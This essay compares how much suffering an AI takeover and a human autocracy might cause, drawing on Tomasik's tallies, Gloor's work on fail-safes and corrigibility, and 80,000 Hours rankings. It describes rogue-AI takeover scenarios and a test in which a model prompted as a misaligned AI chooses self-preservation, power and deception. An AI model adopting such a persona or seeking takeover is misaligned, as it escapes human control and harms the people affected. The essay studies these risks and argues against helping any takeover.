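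A model may not need retraining to behave very differently. To check its test questions, *Alignment Pretraining* gave GPT-5.2 two sets of instructions. The model chose misaligned answers less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when the instructions described a misaligned AI that puts self-preservation, power and deception above human values. The test only shows that the model can recognise and play both roles, but it is relevant to an argument among Davidson's readers. One called Claude a fictional character that acts nicely because its training and instructions tell it to. Another replied that someone who plays a role in every relevant situation has become that person. A third pointed out that ruling the world is so unlike anything in training that the role might not last.

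All of this is weak evidence about a future ruler. The researchers created the malicious models on purpose, and answering a question cruelly is much easier than taking over the world and building a civilisation around cruelty. The friendly behaviour of ordinary models is also weak evidence, for similar reasons. But the experiments do show that a small amount of training can change an AI's character a lot, so it would be unwise to treat the chance of a cruel AI as zero.

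Even a small chance of an equally terrible AI takeover could matter. In the earlier example, a one-in-250 chance raised the break-even share of extreme sadists among autocrats to 0.8%, which is roughly what we would expect if 17% of autocrats were malevolent and one in 20 of those were that extreme. A more informative experiment would test whether a model gives up something it has been working towards to hurt someone, when it gains nothing by doing so and nobody has asked it to. If models with ordinary training never did this and people with dark traits sometimes did, Davidson's claim about sadism would have much better support.

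## Attempts to estimate both futures side by side

Indifference, cruelty, threats and the selection of rulers don't all make the same future worse, so a ranking depends on how large each effect is. Tomasik is one of the few people who have tried to quantify these effects. In his essay on AI and future suffering, he lists and scores the main sources of suffering under a typical rogue AI and under what he calls a human-inspired AI.

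His rogue AI scenario is close to an AI takeover. His human-inspired AI scenario is much less like an autocracy, because the AI pursues the values of humans in general. Some people in that future are environmentalists, some are sadists and many feel empathy, but none of them rules the rest.

### Tomasik's tally

Tomasik uses arbitrary units in which suffering is negative and prevented suffering is positive. He calls the figures "made-up estimates" and puts a question mark after one of them. He doesn't add them up, so the sums in the last row are not his.

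| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme projects that humans would think crazy | −10 | – |
| Wild animals on Earth and other planets | – | −0.2 |
| Simulations of nature for environmentalists | – | −3 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | – | −100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | – | −15 |
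| Ways to make the universe larger or longer-lasting | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | – | +50 |
| **Sum** | **−210** | **−228.2** |

Tomasik lowers some of his estimates of suffering in the human future because he expects people to act on empathy. He thinks they would make painful experiments more humane, as they have tried to do with animal research, and design kinder software. But he also expects them to need more software than a paperclip-making AI would, because a simulated happy life takes computing power for as long as it lasts, whereas a paperclip can lie around for ages once it is made.

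The largest human figure, −100, is for simulations that people want for their own sake. Tomasik mentions violent video games with conscious monsters, and a simulated party where spiders on the ceiling eat insects that nobody thinks about. He chose a large figure because people might run enormous numbers of these simulations and a few could be horrific, though he doesn't expect most of them to contain intense suffering.

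The entries for a larger universe are the most speculative. Tomasik imagines that an advanced civilisation might discover how to create more universe, or to fit far more computation into the one we have. A rogue AI would want this because it could then achieve more of its goal. Humans would probably want it too, but he gives them a slightly lower figure because some might object to re-creating the Holocaust in new parts of the cosmos. Both figures are expected values, so a score of −100 could represent a one-in-a-million chance of something a million times worse.

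The +50 is for discoveries that would help humans reduce suffering in ways nobody can imagine yet. Tomasik adds that humans might respond to some discoveries worse than a rogue AI would, for example by creating more animal-like minds.

### How easily the order changes

The human-inspired AI comes out worse by 18.2 units, or about 9% of the rogue AI's total. Changing one or two entries can widen this gap or reverse it.

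| Change to the tally | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | −210 | −228.2 |
| Leave out the larger universe | −110 | −158.2 |
| Score valued simulations at −20 | −210 | −148.2 |
| Make both of these changes | −110 | −78.2 |
| Leave out sadists | −210 | −213.2 |
| Assume the AI wants to minimise something | −60 | −228.2 |

A reader who considers larger universes too speculative to count would put the human side further behind. But one who expects people to run few simulations containing suffering, or to check them for suffering first, would put the human side well ahead. The human figure for valued simulations only has to improve from −100 to about −82 for the two columns to tie.

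Sadism makes surprisingly little difference to Tomasik's tally. Without sadists, the human-inspired AI would still score slightly worse than the rogue one. In his estimates, humans cause so much suffering mainly because they like having minds around.

The last row is based on a variation that Tomasik proposed. For an AI that aims to minimise something, such as cancer, he changes the entry for a larger universe from −100 to perhaps +50. He halved the size because he supposed that expanding the universe might be twice as easy as shrinking it. If one rogue AI in five were a minimiser, the average for rogue AIs would be −180.

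Modest errors in Tomasik's twelve figures could reverse his ranking. In a rough test where each figure is equally likely to be half or double what he wrote, independently of the others, the human-inspired AI scores worse in 56% of the possible combinations and the rogue AI in the other 44%. A factor of two would be a remarkably small error for a forecast about other galaxies, and Tomasik says his analysis has "huge error bars".

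### What the tally leaves out

Neither column includes near misses, although Tomasik discusses them right after. They would belong in the rogue column, and adding a 1% chance of a near miss that causes 1,820 units of suffering would close the gap between the columns.

The rogue column also leaves out any minds that the AI wants for their own sake. This is reasonable for a paperclip maximiser but less so for an AI trained on human text. If such an AI picked up even a quarter of the human interest in creating minds, and treated them as badly, the rogue column would fall by another 25 to −235, making it worse than the human one.

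Neither column has an entry for threats, which could make either side worse.

The tally also leaves out happiness, because Tomasik was asking only about suffering. It can therefore rank the two futures on the strict view but not on a negative-leaning one, where the break-even exchange rate depends on how much happiness each future contains. The simulations that give humans their largest negative score would probably also produce most of the happiness in the human future, so someone with an exchange rate of 2 or 3 could accept the −100 and still think those simulations were well worth running.

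### From human values to one man's values

To adapt the human column to an autocracy, we have to ask which entries depend on the ruler's character. Sadism, valued simulations, the treatment of nature and the use of moral discoveries depend on it almost entirely. Subroutines and experiments depend on it only partly, because engineering determines how much labour and research the ruler needs, while he decides whether to spend more resources on painless methods. Whether anyone can enlarge the universe depends on physics, but he would decide whether to try.

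The changes below are illustrations, not estimates by Tomasik or anyone else. For comparison, his rogue AI scores −210.

| Autocrat | Sum |
|---|---|
| Sadism causes ten times as much suffering | −363.2 |
| Ignores every discovery about reducing suffering | −278.2 |
| Both | −413.2 |
| Ignores such discoveries, wants few simulations and no larger universe | −128.2 |

A tenfold increase in the sadism entry needs justification, because putting one person in charge doesn't by itself increase expected sadism. If 1% of people are sadists and everybody gets an equal share of the universe, sadists control 1% of it. If one person gets everything and has a 1% chance of being a sadist, sadists still control 1% on average. The expected suffering is the same as long as suffering grows in proportion to the resources sadists control.

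An autocracy could be worse than this because the selection of rulers may favour sadists, and a sadist who rules alone has no laws or neighbours to stop him. Together these factors might easily multiply the entry by ten, from −15 to −150, which would match a 15% chance of a ruler who causes 1,000 units of suffering through sadism alone. But if sadists lose interest in adding victims, as some people expect, one who owned everything might cause little more suffering than one with a small share, and the entry could shrink.

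Losing the +50 is easier to defend. In a free society, anyone who discovered that a common kind of software suffers could publish the finding and campaign for change, whereas under an autocrat they would have to reach and persuade one person. A few autocrats would listen and act faster than any parliament, so a fairer figure might lie between 0 and +50.

The last row describes a selfish ruler who keeps a small court and leaves most of space alone. He learns nothing and has no particular concern for anyone's welfare, yet he scores better than the rogue AI. In this row, valued simulations count for −20 and the larger universe counts for 0. If his sadism entry were also ten times as large, he would score −263.2 and fall behind the rogue AI again, so with these figures, how much of space he wants matters about as much as how cruel he is.

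### Whether humans in space would add suffering

Tomasik has also estimated a probability of about 70% that space settlement by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevents. This estimate compares human settlement with no settlement, rather than with a future controlled by AI.

His main reason is that life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and a civilisation that captured much more could run many orders of magnitude more minds than the planet ever held. Unless suffering among those minds was extremely rare, total suffering would increase.

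David Pearce gives the most hopeful reply, proposing "cosmic rescue missions" to relieve the suffering of wild animals on other planets. Tomasik likes the idea but sees several problems. Nobody has found any such animals, and life elsewhere may consist mainly of bacteria and plants. Environmentalists might want to leave alien habitats alone, and others might not want to spend the energy. Spreading life, by accident or on purpose, would also be easier than rescuing it. He thinks settlement would probably increase suffering even if every planet within reach had suffering animals and humanity was determined to help them.

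Others argue that humanity should spread first and decide later, because our descendants will know more and can stop if expansion turns out to be a mistake. Tomasik doubts they would stop. If people discovered a vast new source of computing power, he expects most would want to use it to run more minds.

Elsewhere in the same essay he uses a simple model to ask whether humans should settle space before aliens do. For the sake of argument, he gives settlement guided by human values a score of −0.5 and settlement by random aliens a score of −1. He also allows for a rogue AI taking over from humans, and at first gives it −1 as well. If human values are certain to stay in control, humans going first reduces expected suffering only if the chance of aliens coming later is above 50%. With an even chance that human values lose control, the expected score of settlement from Earth is

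0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.75

and the chance of aliens would have to be above 75%. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident about aliens.

In this model human values cause half as much suffering as a rogue AI, but in the tally they cause 9% more. If we put the tally's ratio into the model, a human-led future scores about −1.09 and settlement from Earth about −1.04. That is worse than certain settlement by aliens, so settlement from Earth is the worse outcome however likely alien settlement is. Tomasik chose the −0.5 only to explore what would follow if humans were kinder than aliens, and he says the reverse could be true. Human computations might contain more of what we value and also more of what we dread. His two essays therefore don't contradict each other, but someone who read only one could come away with the opposite ranking to someone who read only the other.

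### Gloor on aligning AI

Lukas Gloor shares most of Tomasik's assumptions but is more hopeful about human control. He thinks AI alignment work is probably positive from a suffering-focused perspective, though its effects could vary widely. He expects it to be roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers pay little attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly positive if they take care to avoid them.

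Gloor thinks successful alignment could prevent most of the suffering that an AI-controlled future would otherwise contain, mainly because of how a compassionate AI would act. It might still use robots and simulations, but it would accept slightly less efficient robots and run fewer, less detailed simulations. In Tomasik's tally, human empathy lowers the score for experiments only from 80 to 60. Their most important disagreement may be over how far compassion would reduce suffering.

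Gloor's list of dangers is similar to Tomasik's. People value minds, so an AI that shares their values could create minds whose suffering people overlook, such as the characters in advanced video games. An AI could lock in a definition of suffering that leaves out insect-like digital minds. The people in control might hate some group, or might give everyone, including a few sadists, an astronomical share of resources to use as they please. Partly successful alignment could also lead to a near miss.

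An autocracy is one of the ways in which alignment can succeed and still turn out badly, so Gloor's verdict could be right even if autocracy is worse than AI takeover. Suppose alignment work changes the outcome in 100 possible worlds where a rogue AI would have caused 210 units of suffering each, or 21,000 in total. In 80 of them compassionate people end up in charge, causing 20 units each. In 19, an autocrat causes 228 units each, and one world is a near miss with 10,000. The new total is

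80 × 20 + 19 × 228 + 10,000 = 15,932

so the work has reduced suffering by about a quarter. The 19 worlds with an autocrat are slightly worse than before, but the 80 compassionate ones more than make up for them. If there were two near misses and 18 autocrats, the total would be 25,704 and the work would have done harm. These numbers are invented, but they show how Gloor can expect alignment work to help on balance and still consider it risky. They also show why his verdict can't settle how an autocrat compares with a rogue AI.

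### Comparisons since 2025

More people have compared a human takeover with an AI takeover since Davidson published his note in 2025. He leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad, but he doesn't give either future a score. No estimate from 2025 or 2026 seems to give separate figures for the suffering in each.

Readers of Davidson's note on LessWrong didn't give figures either. One thought human and AI takeovers would have fairly similar distributions of outcomes. They expected many alien values to lead to extinction and worried that a partly aligned AI could be worse. Another complained that people were reading the title's "might be worse" as "will be worse in expectation".

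In online debates about using AI to seize power, people sometimes suppose that a human takeover might be a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, though they don't offer this as an estimate. One participant took it to mean losing 10% of the future's value instead of nearly all of it. A ratio like this doesn't show which future contains more suffering. An AI that left the universe lifeless would destroy everything of value but cause no further suffering, while an autocrat who preserved 90% of the future's potential value might still keep billions of minds in agony.

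A ranking of problems can mislead in the same way, because how pressing a problem is depends on how likely and how solvable it is, as well as how bad it would be. In *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that advises people on how to do good, describes the concentration of power as among the world's most pressing problems, but it ranks AI takeover first. Someone who thought autocracy would cause twice as much suffering as AI takeover could agree with this order if they also thought AI takeover was three times as likely. 80,000 Hours also says it is highly uncertain about the scope of the power concentration problem and about possible solutions.

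### Why the answers differ

Some of these disagreements are only apparent, because the authors are answering different questions. Tomasik's 70% compares human settlement with none, his tally compares a rogue AI with human values in general, and Gloor is judging a kind of research. Someone could accept all three without taking a position on autocracy.

The main disagreement is about what humans would do with minds they control. Tomasik worries that people would fill the universe with minds because they like them, while a typical AI would create only the ones it needs. Gloor shares this worry but expects compassionate people to prevent most of the harm. Davidson is more concerned with whether a person who seizes power would be compassionate. An autocrat may combine the desire for minds as company and entertainment that worries Tomasik with the lack of compassion that concerns Davidson. He could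 also have neither the desire for company nor the compassion, like the selfish ruler with the small court.

They also imagine different AIs. Tomasik's typical rogue AI has goals with no connection to people, while Davidson starts from today's chatbots, which behave kindly most of the time. If Davidson is right about future AIs, the rogue column's figures for subroutines and experiments are too pessimistic. Halving both would raise the rogue AI's score from −210 to −160. But an AI with human-like kindness would probably also have human-like interests, which could lead it to run the simulations that make Tomasik's human column so bad.

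### Whether such figures can support a ranking

The ranking of two futures is less sensitive to error when the gap between them is larger. The autocrat scores −413.2 when his sadism entry is ten times as large and he ignores moral discoveries. If each figure could again be half or double, this autocrat would cause more suffering than the rogue AI in 91% of combinations, compared with the earlier 56%. But the test assumes the factor of ten, which is itself a guess about how much crueller an autocrat would be than people in general.

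Errors about whether digital minds can suffer, or about how much of space a civilisation can reach, would change both columns by roughly the same proportion, so the ratio between the columns is more trustworthy than either sum. But some kinds of mind may be more likely to suffer than others, and Tomasik expects humans to simulate minds like their own. If subroutines couldn't suffer but simulated people could, the scores would be −190 and −198.2, and the order would stay the same.

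The choice of entries may be a bigger problem than the numbers. The human column has eight entries and the rogue column only four. This could be because humans would cause suffering in more ways, or because we know humans much better. It's much easier to think of video games, sadists and nature lovers than to imagine what an AI with unfamiliar goals might want. A long list of specific human faults can therefore look worse than a vague entry for strange AI behaviour, even if the vague entry should be larger. Tomasik allows that considerations he hasn't mentioned may "dominate everything else".

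The units also can't be checked. The scores of −80 for experiments and −20 for subroutines mean that Tomasik expects experiments to cause four times as much suffering, but no observation so far could show that the true ratio is 4 rather than 40. Forecasters improve by learning when they were wrong, and nobody will know whether this forecast was right until long after it could be useful.

For these reasons, none of the published figures can show whether AI takeover or human autocracy contains less suffering. They are more useful for working out what a person would have to believe to prefer one outcome. With valued simulations at −20, for example, the sadism entry would have to go from −15 to about −77 before the human future scored worse than the rogue AI's. So someone who expects an autocrat to want few simulations should rank his rule below an AI's only if they think sadism would do about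 five times as much harm under him as in Tomasik's human future. People can use evidence on dark traits and on who gains power to debate that factor, but not to debate the figure of −228.2.

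## What the ranking implies for action

If someone weighs the evidence and concludes that AI takeover would contain less suffering than rule by an autocrat, it doesn't follow that they should help a misaligned AI escape, or do nothing to stop it. Thinking that autocracy is the lesser evil is no better a reason to help an autocrat.

### Why not bring about the lesser evil

The comparison assumes that one of the takeovers has already happened, but people might still share control of advanced AI, for example through elected governments, courts and treaties. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an autocracy would contain 230 units of suffering, an AI takeover 200 and shared human control 40. If q is the probability that an autocrat takes over, and control otherwise stays shared, the expected suffering is 230q + 40(1 − q). Causing an AI takeover would reduce expected suffering only if q were above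 about 84%.

The figure of 40 is open to dispute. Tomasik's tally gives human values in general a slightly worse score than a rogue AI, and on that estimate shared control would be no better than either takeover. But modest errors in his figures could reverse that order. People who share control can change course if they learn they guessed wrong, whereas nobody can undo a takeover that locks in.

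Most moral views also forbid helping anyone take over the world, since this would mean deceiving people, taking away their say over their own lives and perhaps getting many of them killed. Someone who ranks outcomes by suffering alone can accept rules against such acts too.

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) warns that people at AI companies might break these rules. In its scenario, the public votes to keep humans in charge, but employees release AIs they expect to govern better. It cites Davidson's note as a sign of such thinking, but concedes that he compares AI with a single human ruler, not with democracies. The essay is about people who want to fill the universe with blissful AIs, which is not a goal of a strict suffering-focused view. It offers little evidence that anyone would act this way, but it shows how easily readers can mistake a ranking of two disasters for a recommendation.

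### Cooperating with people who hold other views

Gloor gives two further reasons for restraint. One is moral uncertainty. Someone who finds suffering-focused ethics plausible but isn't sure of it should look for projects that are also good according to other plausible views. The other is cooperation, which applies even to someone who is sure. People with different values can each achieve more if they give extra weight to projects that others welcome and less to projects that others would hate.

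For example, plan A might prevent 10 units of suffering but destroy much happiness, while plan B prevents 8 units and destroys no happiness. On the strict view, plan A is better. But if choosing plan B persuades people who value happiness to take a precaution that prevents another 5 units, cooperation prevents 13. Gloor therefore says that people focused on suffering should not increase the risk of extinction, even though he thinks that reducing extinction risks other than AI may be bad by their own standards.

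One objection is that if supporters of suffering-focused ethics do only what everyone else accepts, their view makes no difference where it disagrees with others. The other side might also never take the extra precaution, either because it doesn't notice the concession or because it has no reason to repay a small minority.

Gloor limits how much to concede to views that prize future happiness. Some people argue that even a 1–20% credence in such views makes preventing extinction a top priority, because later generations could still decide against settling space. He replies that this option helps least in the futures that suffering-focused people fear most. If wise and compassionate people end up in charge, they will already have avoided most of the bad futures, and otherwise nobody will ask them. An autocracy is a clear example, since the autocrat's subjects would have no say.

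So the objection counts somewhat against giving up suffering-focused priorities, but much less against refusing to cause a takeover. Someone who cooperates can still choose which kind of takeover to try to prevent.

### The value of one more person's work

That choice doesn't depend only on which takeover is worse. The value of a project is roughly

expected suffering averted = probability shifted × suffering averted if it succeeds

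With the numbers above, replacing an AI takeover with shared control averts 160 units, and replacing an autocracy averts 190. Suppose a small team could reduce the probability of an AI takeover by 0.03 percentage points, or the probability of an autocracy by 0.01.

| Project | Suffering averted if it succeeds | Probability shifted | Expected suffering averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing AI takeover | 160 | 0.03% | 0.048 |
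| Preventing autocracy | 190 | 0.01% | 0.019 |

Autocracy is the worse outcome here, but the team does more than twice as much good by working on AI takeover.

Crowding could reverse this. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and only tens on many other risks. If every doubling of a field reduced its risk by the same amount, one more person would achieve 20 times as much in a field of 50 as in a field of 1,000. But a new field may not yet be able to use more people well. Someone from the funder Coefficient Giving expected the first 50 people working on extreme power concentration to have a rough time, in a reply to *New 80k problem profile*, Rose Hadshar's forum post about her 80,000 Hours article on the subject.

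The table is also based on the assumption that success leads to shared control. An autocrat would need aligned AI, so preventing an AI takeover could sometimes lead to an autocracy instead. If that happened half the time, each success would avert only 65 units on average, and the two projects would be about equally valuable. If it happened more than 84% of the time, preventing AI takeover would do harm.

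A commenter on Michelle Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026) suggested that a totalitarian ruler might hand more and more control to an AI to stay in power. Preventing autocracies could then also prevent some AI takeovers.

### Keeping malevolent people from controlling AI

Some measures are worth considering whichever takeover is worse. For instance, having fewer malevolent rulers would reduce suffering under autocracy without making an AI takeover more likely. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* summarises Althaus and Baumann's proposal that psychologists develop better measures of dark traits and test how well they work. Institutions could then make non-malevolence a condition of political office or of influence over powerful technology.

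Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates for such a position are malevolent, and a test catches 8 of them but also wrongly rejects 5% of the others, about 50 people. The malevolent share of the remaining candidates would fall from 1% to 0.2%. If malevolent people are 20 times as likely to seize power, their share among those who succeed would fall from 17% to about 4%.

That is a large benefit, but the harm to innocent people is also large, and the two malevolent candidates who passed might be the best liars. A would-be autocrat who controlled the test could use it to exclude rivals. The test would also do nothing about someone who already runs a country or an AI company. 80,000 Hours knew of very little work on the problem and rates the problem "sometimes recommended", below its top priorities.

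Limiting what any one person can do with AI doesn't require judging anyone's character. Hadshar suggests making visible who is using which AI capabilities and with how much computing power. This could expose a planned coup, but it could also show rivals and thieves where the most powerful systems are.

### Designing AI to fail less badly

In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) argues that avoiding the worst outcomes may be much easier than getting everything right. He uses "fail-safe" for measures that reduce suffering when control fails. One is a simpler, less ambitious backup goal that replaces the main goal if it fails certain safety checks. Another is a dummy goal for testing early systems. This goal should be easy to program and hard enough to achieve that tests show progress, but it should do little harm if a system unexpectedly became superintelligent.

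A backup goal could backfire if the checks triggered it at the wrong moment, and people with different values would have to agree on the checks. Gloor also warns that this research must not speed up AI development. Progress on alignment could make near misses more likely, so he would first solve the problems that could cause the worst near misses.

Designers could also follow Tomasik's preference and give an AI something to minimise, such as cancer, so that it would have no reason to enlarge the universe. But such an AI might not stop when the last cancer was gone. Tomasik expects that even an AI built to kill people would want enormous supercomputers to check that it had finished. Gloor raises a related concern, which he credits to Carl Shulman. A paperclip maximiser could turn any matter it uses for research into paperclips instead, so it has an incentive to keep its research small. An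 AI that only wants to protect one paperclip has no other use for a galaxy, and might fill it with research and defences that involve suffering. An AI that minimises cancer could do the same after eliminating it, so it would also need a reason to leave spare resources alone, such as a strong preference for simple plans.

Gloor thinks people with nearly any other value system would welcome fail-safe measures, or at least not object to them. That seems right if a measure only changes what happens after control has failed. But people who value happiness would object to a design that made failure more likely, or one that left the universe lifeless when it might have contained happy minds.

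Developers would probably have to train today's models to have a backup goal instead of writing it down. The experiments that gave language models surrogate goals are a small step toward this.

### Protecting digital minds

A law against cruelty to digital minds wouldn't bind a dictator or a misaligned AI. It could still reduce suffering after a takeover if it led developers to train AIs that avoid creating suffering, or to find cheap ways of building workers that can't suffer. If such workers were available, an indifferent ruler would have less reason to use ones that can suffer.

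The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* proposes a single programme covering AI welfare, alignment and the concentration of power, with priorities set by importance, tractability and neglectedness. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* urges policymakers and developers to assess how AI systems affect suffering. Lawmakers may be heading in the opposite direction. AI Frontiers reports that several US states have moved to ban legal status for AI and to reject the possibility that it could be conscious.

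Protections for AIs also carry risks. Rules based on a mistaken theory of suffering could protect chatbots that feel nothing and ignore small processes that do feel. Rights to own property or vote could help AIs gain power over humans. A ban on creating miserable minds would avoid much of that risk, because a company could comply by not building them. But companies would give up some performance if the painful design worked better, and inspectors would need a way to recognise suffering, which nobody has yet.

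### Preventing lock-in

If nobody can make their values permanent, later generations can correct mistakes, including mistakes about which minds suffer. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* warns that aligning AI with present values could lock in society's neglect of suffering. It recommends responsible human control and international cooperation based on compassionate values.

One way to keep options open is to make AI corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. Gloor thinks this would give people more time to notice a near miss. However, an AI that accepts correction from whoever controls it is also useful to an autocrat, so it matters who is allowed to give it orders. Gloor also suggests starting with a low-impact AI that only keeps the peace while people think about what they value. But whoever ran that AI would have a great deal of power in the meantime.

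A commenter on Hadshar's post preferred to ban superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. Hadshar replied that less capable AI might be enough to concentrate power, so a ban might have to stop AI development quite soon. Enforcing the ban worldwide could itself require a powerful authority.

Space settlement is another possible point of no return. A commenter on Hutchinson's post argued that whoever reaches other galaxies first may permanently determine how people live there. Hutchinson doubted this, because faster probes might overtake the first ones.

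Keeping everything open also prevents good rules from becoming permanent. A ban on torturing digital minds is less valuable if the next government can repeal it. The ideal would be to lock in a few protections against extreme suffering and leave most other questions open, but people would first have to agree on those protections.

### How people rank the two problems in 2026

In June 2025, 80,000 Hours added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its list of problems. Its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* said that, because so few people work on power grabs, working on them might be even more important than working on AI takeover. In March 2026, the organisation still ranked misaligned AI first and power concentration second. The list is meant to show where an additional person can do the most good, and the organisation is "pretty sure" the order is wrong in at least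 some ways.

Hutchinson asked in May 2026 why people who care about the very long-term future had become more concerned with power concentration. She suggested that alignment looks more promising than it once did, and that AI is improving slowly enough for people to plan how to use it to gain power, but too fast for governments to adapt. She also thought US governance had deteriorated. She was unsure how much of the shift reflected good arguments and how much was fashion.

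The philosopher William MacAskill replied with results from a survey he had run at a meeting called the Existential Security Summit that February. He had asked participants to imagine assigning a highly capable person who could work productively on any of nine problems, and to rank the problems by priority. Their combined ranking was:

1. AI-enabled concentration of human power
2. Misaligned, power-seeking AI
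3. AI's effects on knowledge, coordination and decision-making, tied with governance after the arrival of artificial general intelligence
5. Biological risks
6. The character of AI systems
7. AI wellbeing and rights
8. Acausal trade, or cooperation between agents who can't affect each other
9. Space governance

Only 16 people answered, so one or two of them could have decided the order of neighbouring items, and MacAskill warned that respondents were probably not typical even of the people at the meeting. The question was also about where to send one more person. MacAskill thinks that AI safety still gets perhaps 10 to 100 times as much money and labour from these communities as power concentration does, so someone could put power concentration first and still think AI takeover would be worse.

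Suffering risks weren't among the nine items, but Matthew Rendall suggested in the same discussion that growing concern about them might explain the shift away from extinction. Hutchinson doubted this because she thinks the strongest arguments for worrying about such risks involve alignment failures rather than humans holding power. If she is right, more attention to suffering should have moved people towards work on misaligned AI. The essay on fanaticism gives reasons to disagree with her, at least about the worst outcomes.

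Hadshar doesn't base her concern about power concentration on suffering either. She finds the arguments from common sense and aesthetics most persuasive, and dislikes the idea of a universe dominated by one actor. The commenter from Coefficient Giving considered the risk at least as great as that of AI takeover, but didn't mention suffering.

Another commenter was optimistic, arguing that most people don't care much what happens in distant galaxies, so those who want to prevent suffering there could win their agreement by offering little in return. That would work only while people who care about suffering still had something to offer.
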